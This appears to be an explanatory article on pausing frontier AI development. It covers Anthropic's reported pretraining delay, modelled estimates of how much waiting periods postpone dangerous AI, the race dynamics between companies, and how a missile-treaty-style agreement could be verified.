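Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for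 research into more capable ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it, but it would do much less to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
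|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for the whole industry | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
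| The same 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

In the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay would postpone superintelligence by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though the project thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 37 days, since researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies keep observing them as progress accelerates. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result does not independently support that model.

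All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds up, and they measure only one benefit. Anthropic could also use the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, which would improve security even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much a company has stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had only finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

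### Why the field carries on

A company can pause alone, but the field moves as fast as the fastest company still working. Suppose five companies would develop a dangerous capability after 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 months. If the first company stops for good, the capability arrives after 13 months. If the first four stop, it arrives after 16 months, so four companies have given up their work for a four-month delay. Preventing the capability would require the fifth company to stop as well.

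In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies described the same difficulty in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

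In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. That promise would matter most if other companies had reached the same conclusion, since otherwise they could carry on without Anthropic.

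Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the race allowed. He and Amodei differ mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, far more than the United States could gain by slowing down until its lead was gone.

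### An agreement to stop

Any agreement to slow AI development would need some way to catch cheating. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that the leading companies would all have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the proposal was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

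The missile treaty is an encouraging precedent in some ways. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Inspectors could similarly visit large data centres, count chips and measure electricity use. They would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a forbidden model or running an existing one for customers, and harder still to detect a new idea that made training cheaper.

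An agreement doesn't have to include every country at the start. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with regulation inside the United States. The US government could bind several of the leading companies at once, which would remove much of the competitive pressure between them, though not the pressure from China. The United States and China have taken a smaller step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help them tell a runaway AI from an attack, but it doesn't commit either country to stop an AI system.

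OpenAI now also accepts some limit in principle. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and his colleagues published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would be easiest to enforce before anyone trained a model that exceeded it. If a company had already released the weights of such a model, inspectors would have to search for a file small enough to fit on a portable drive.
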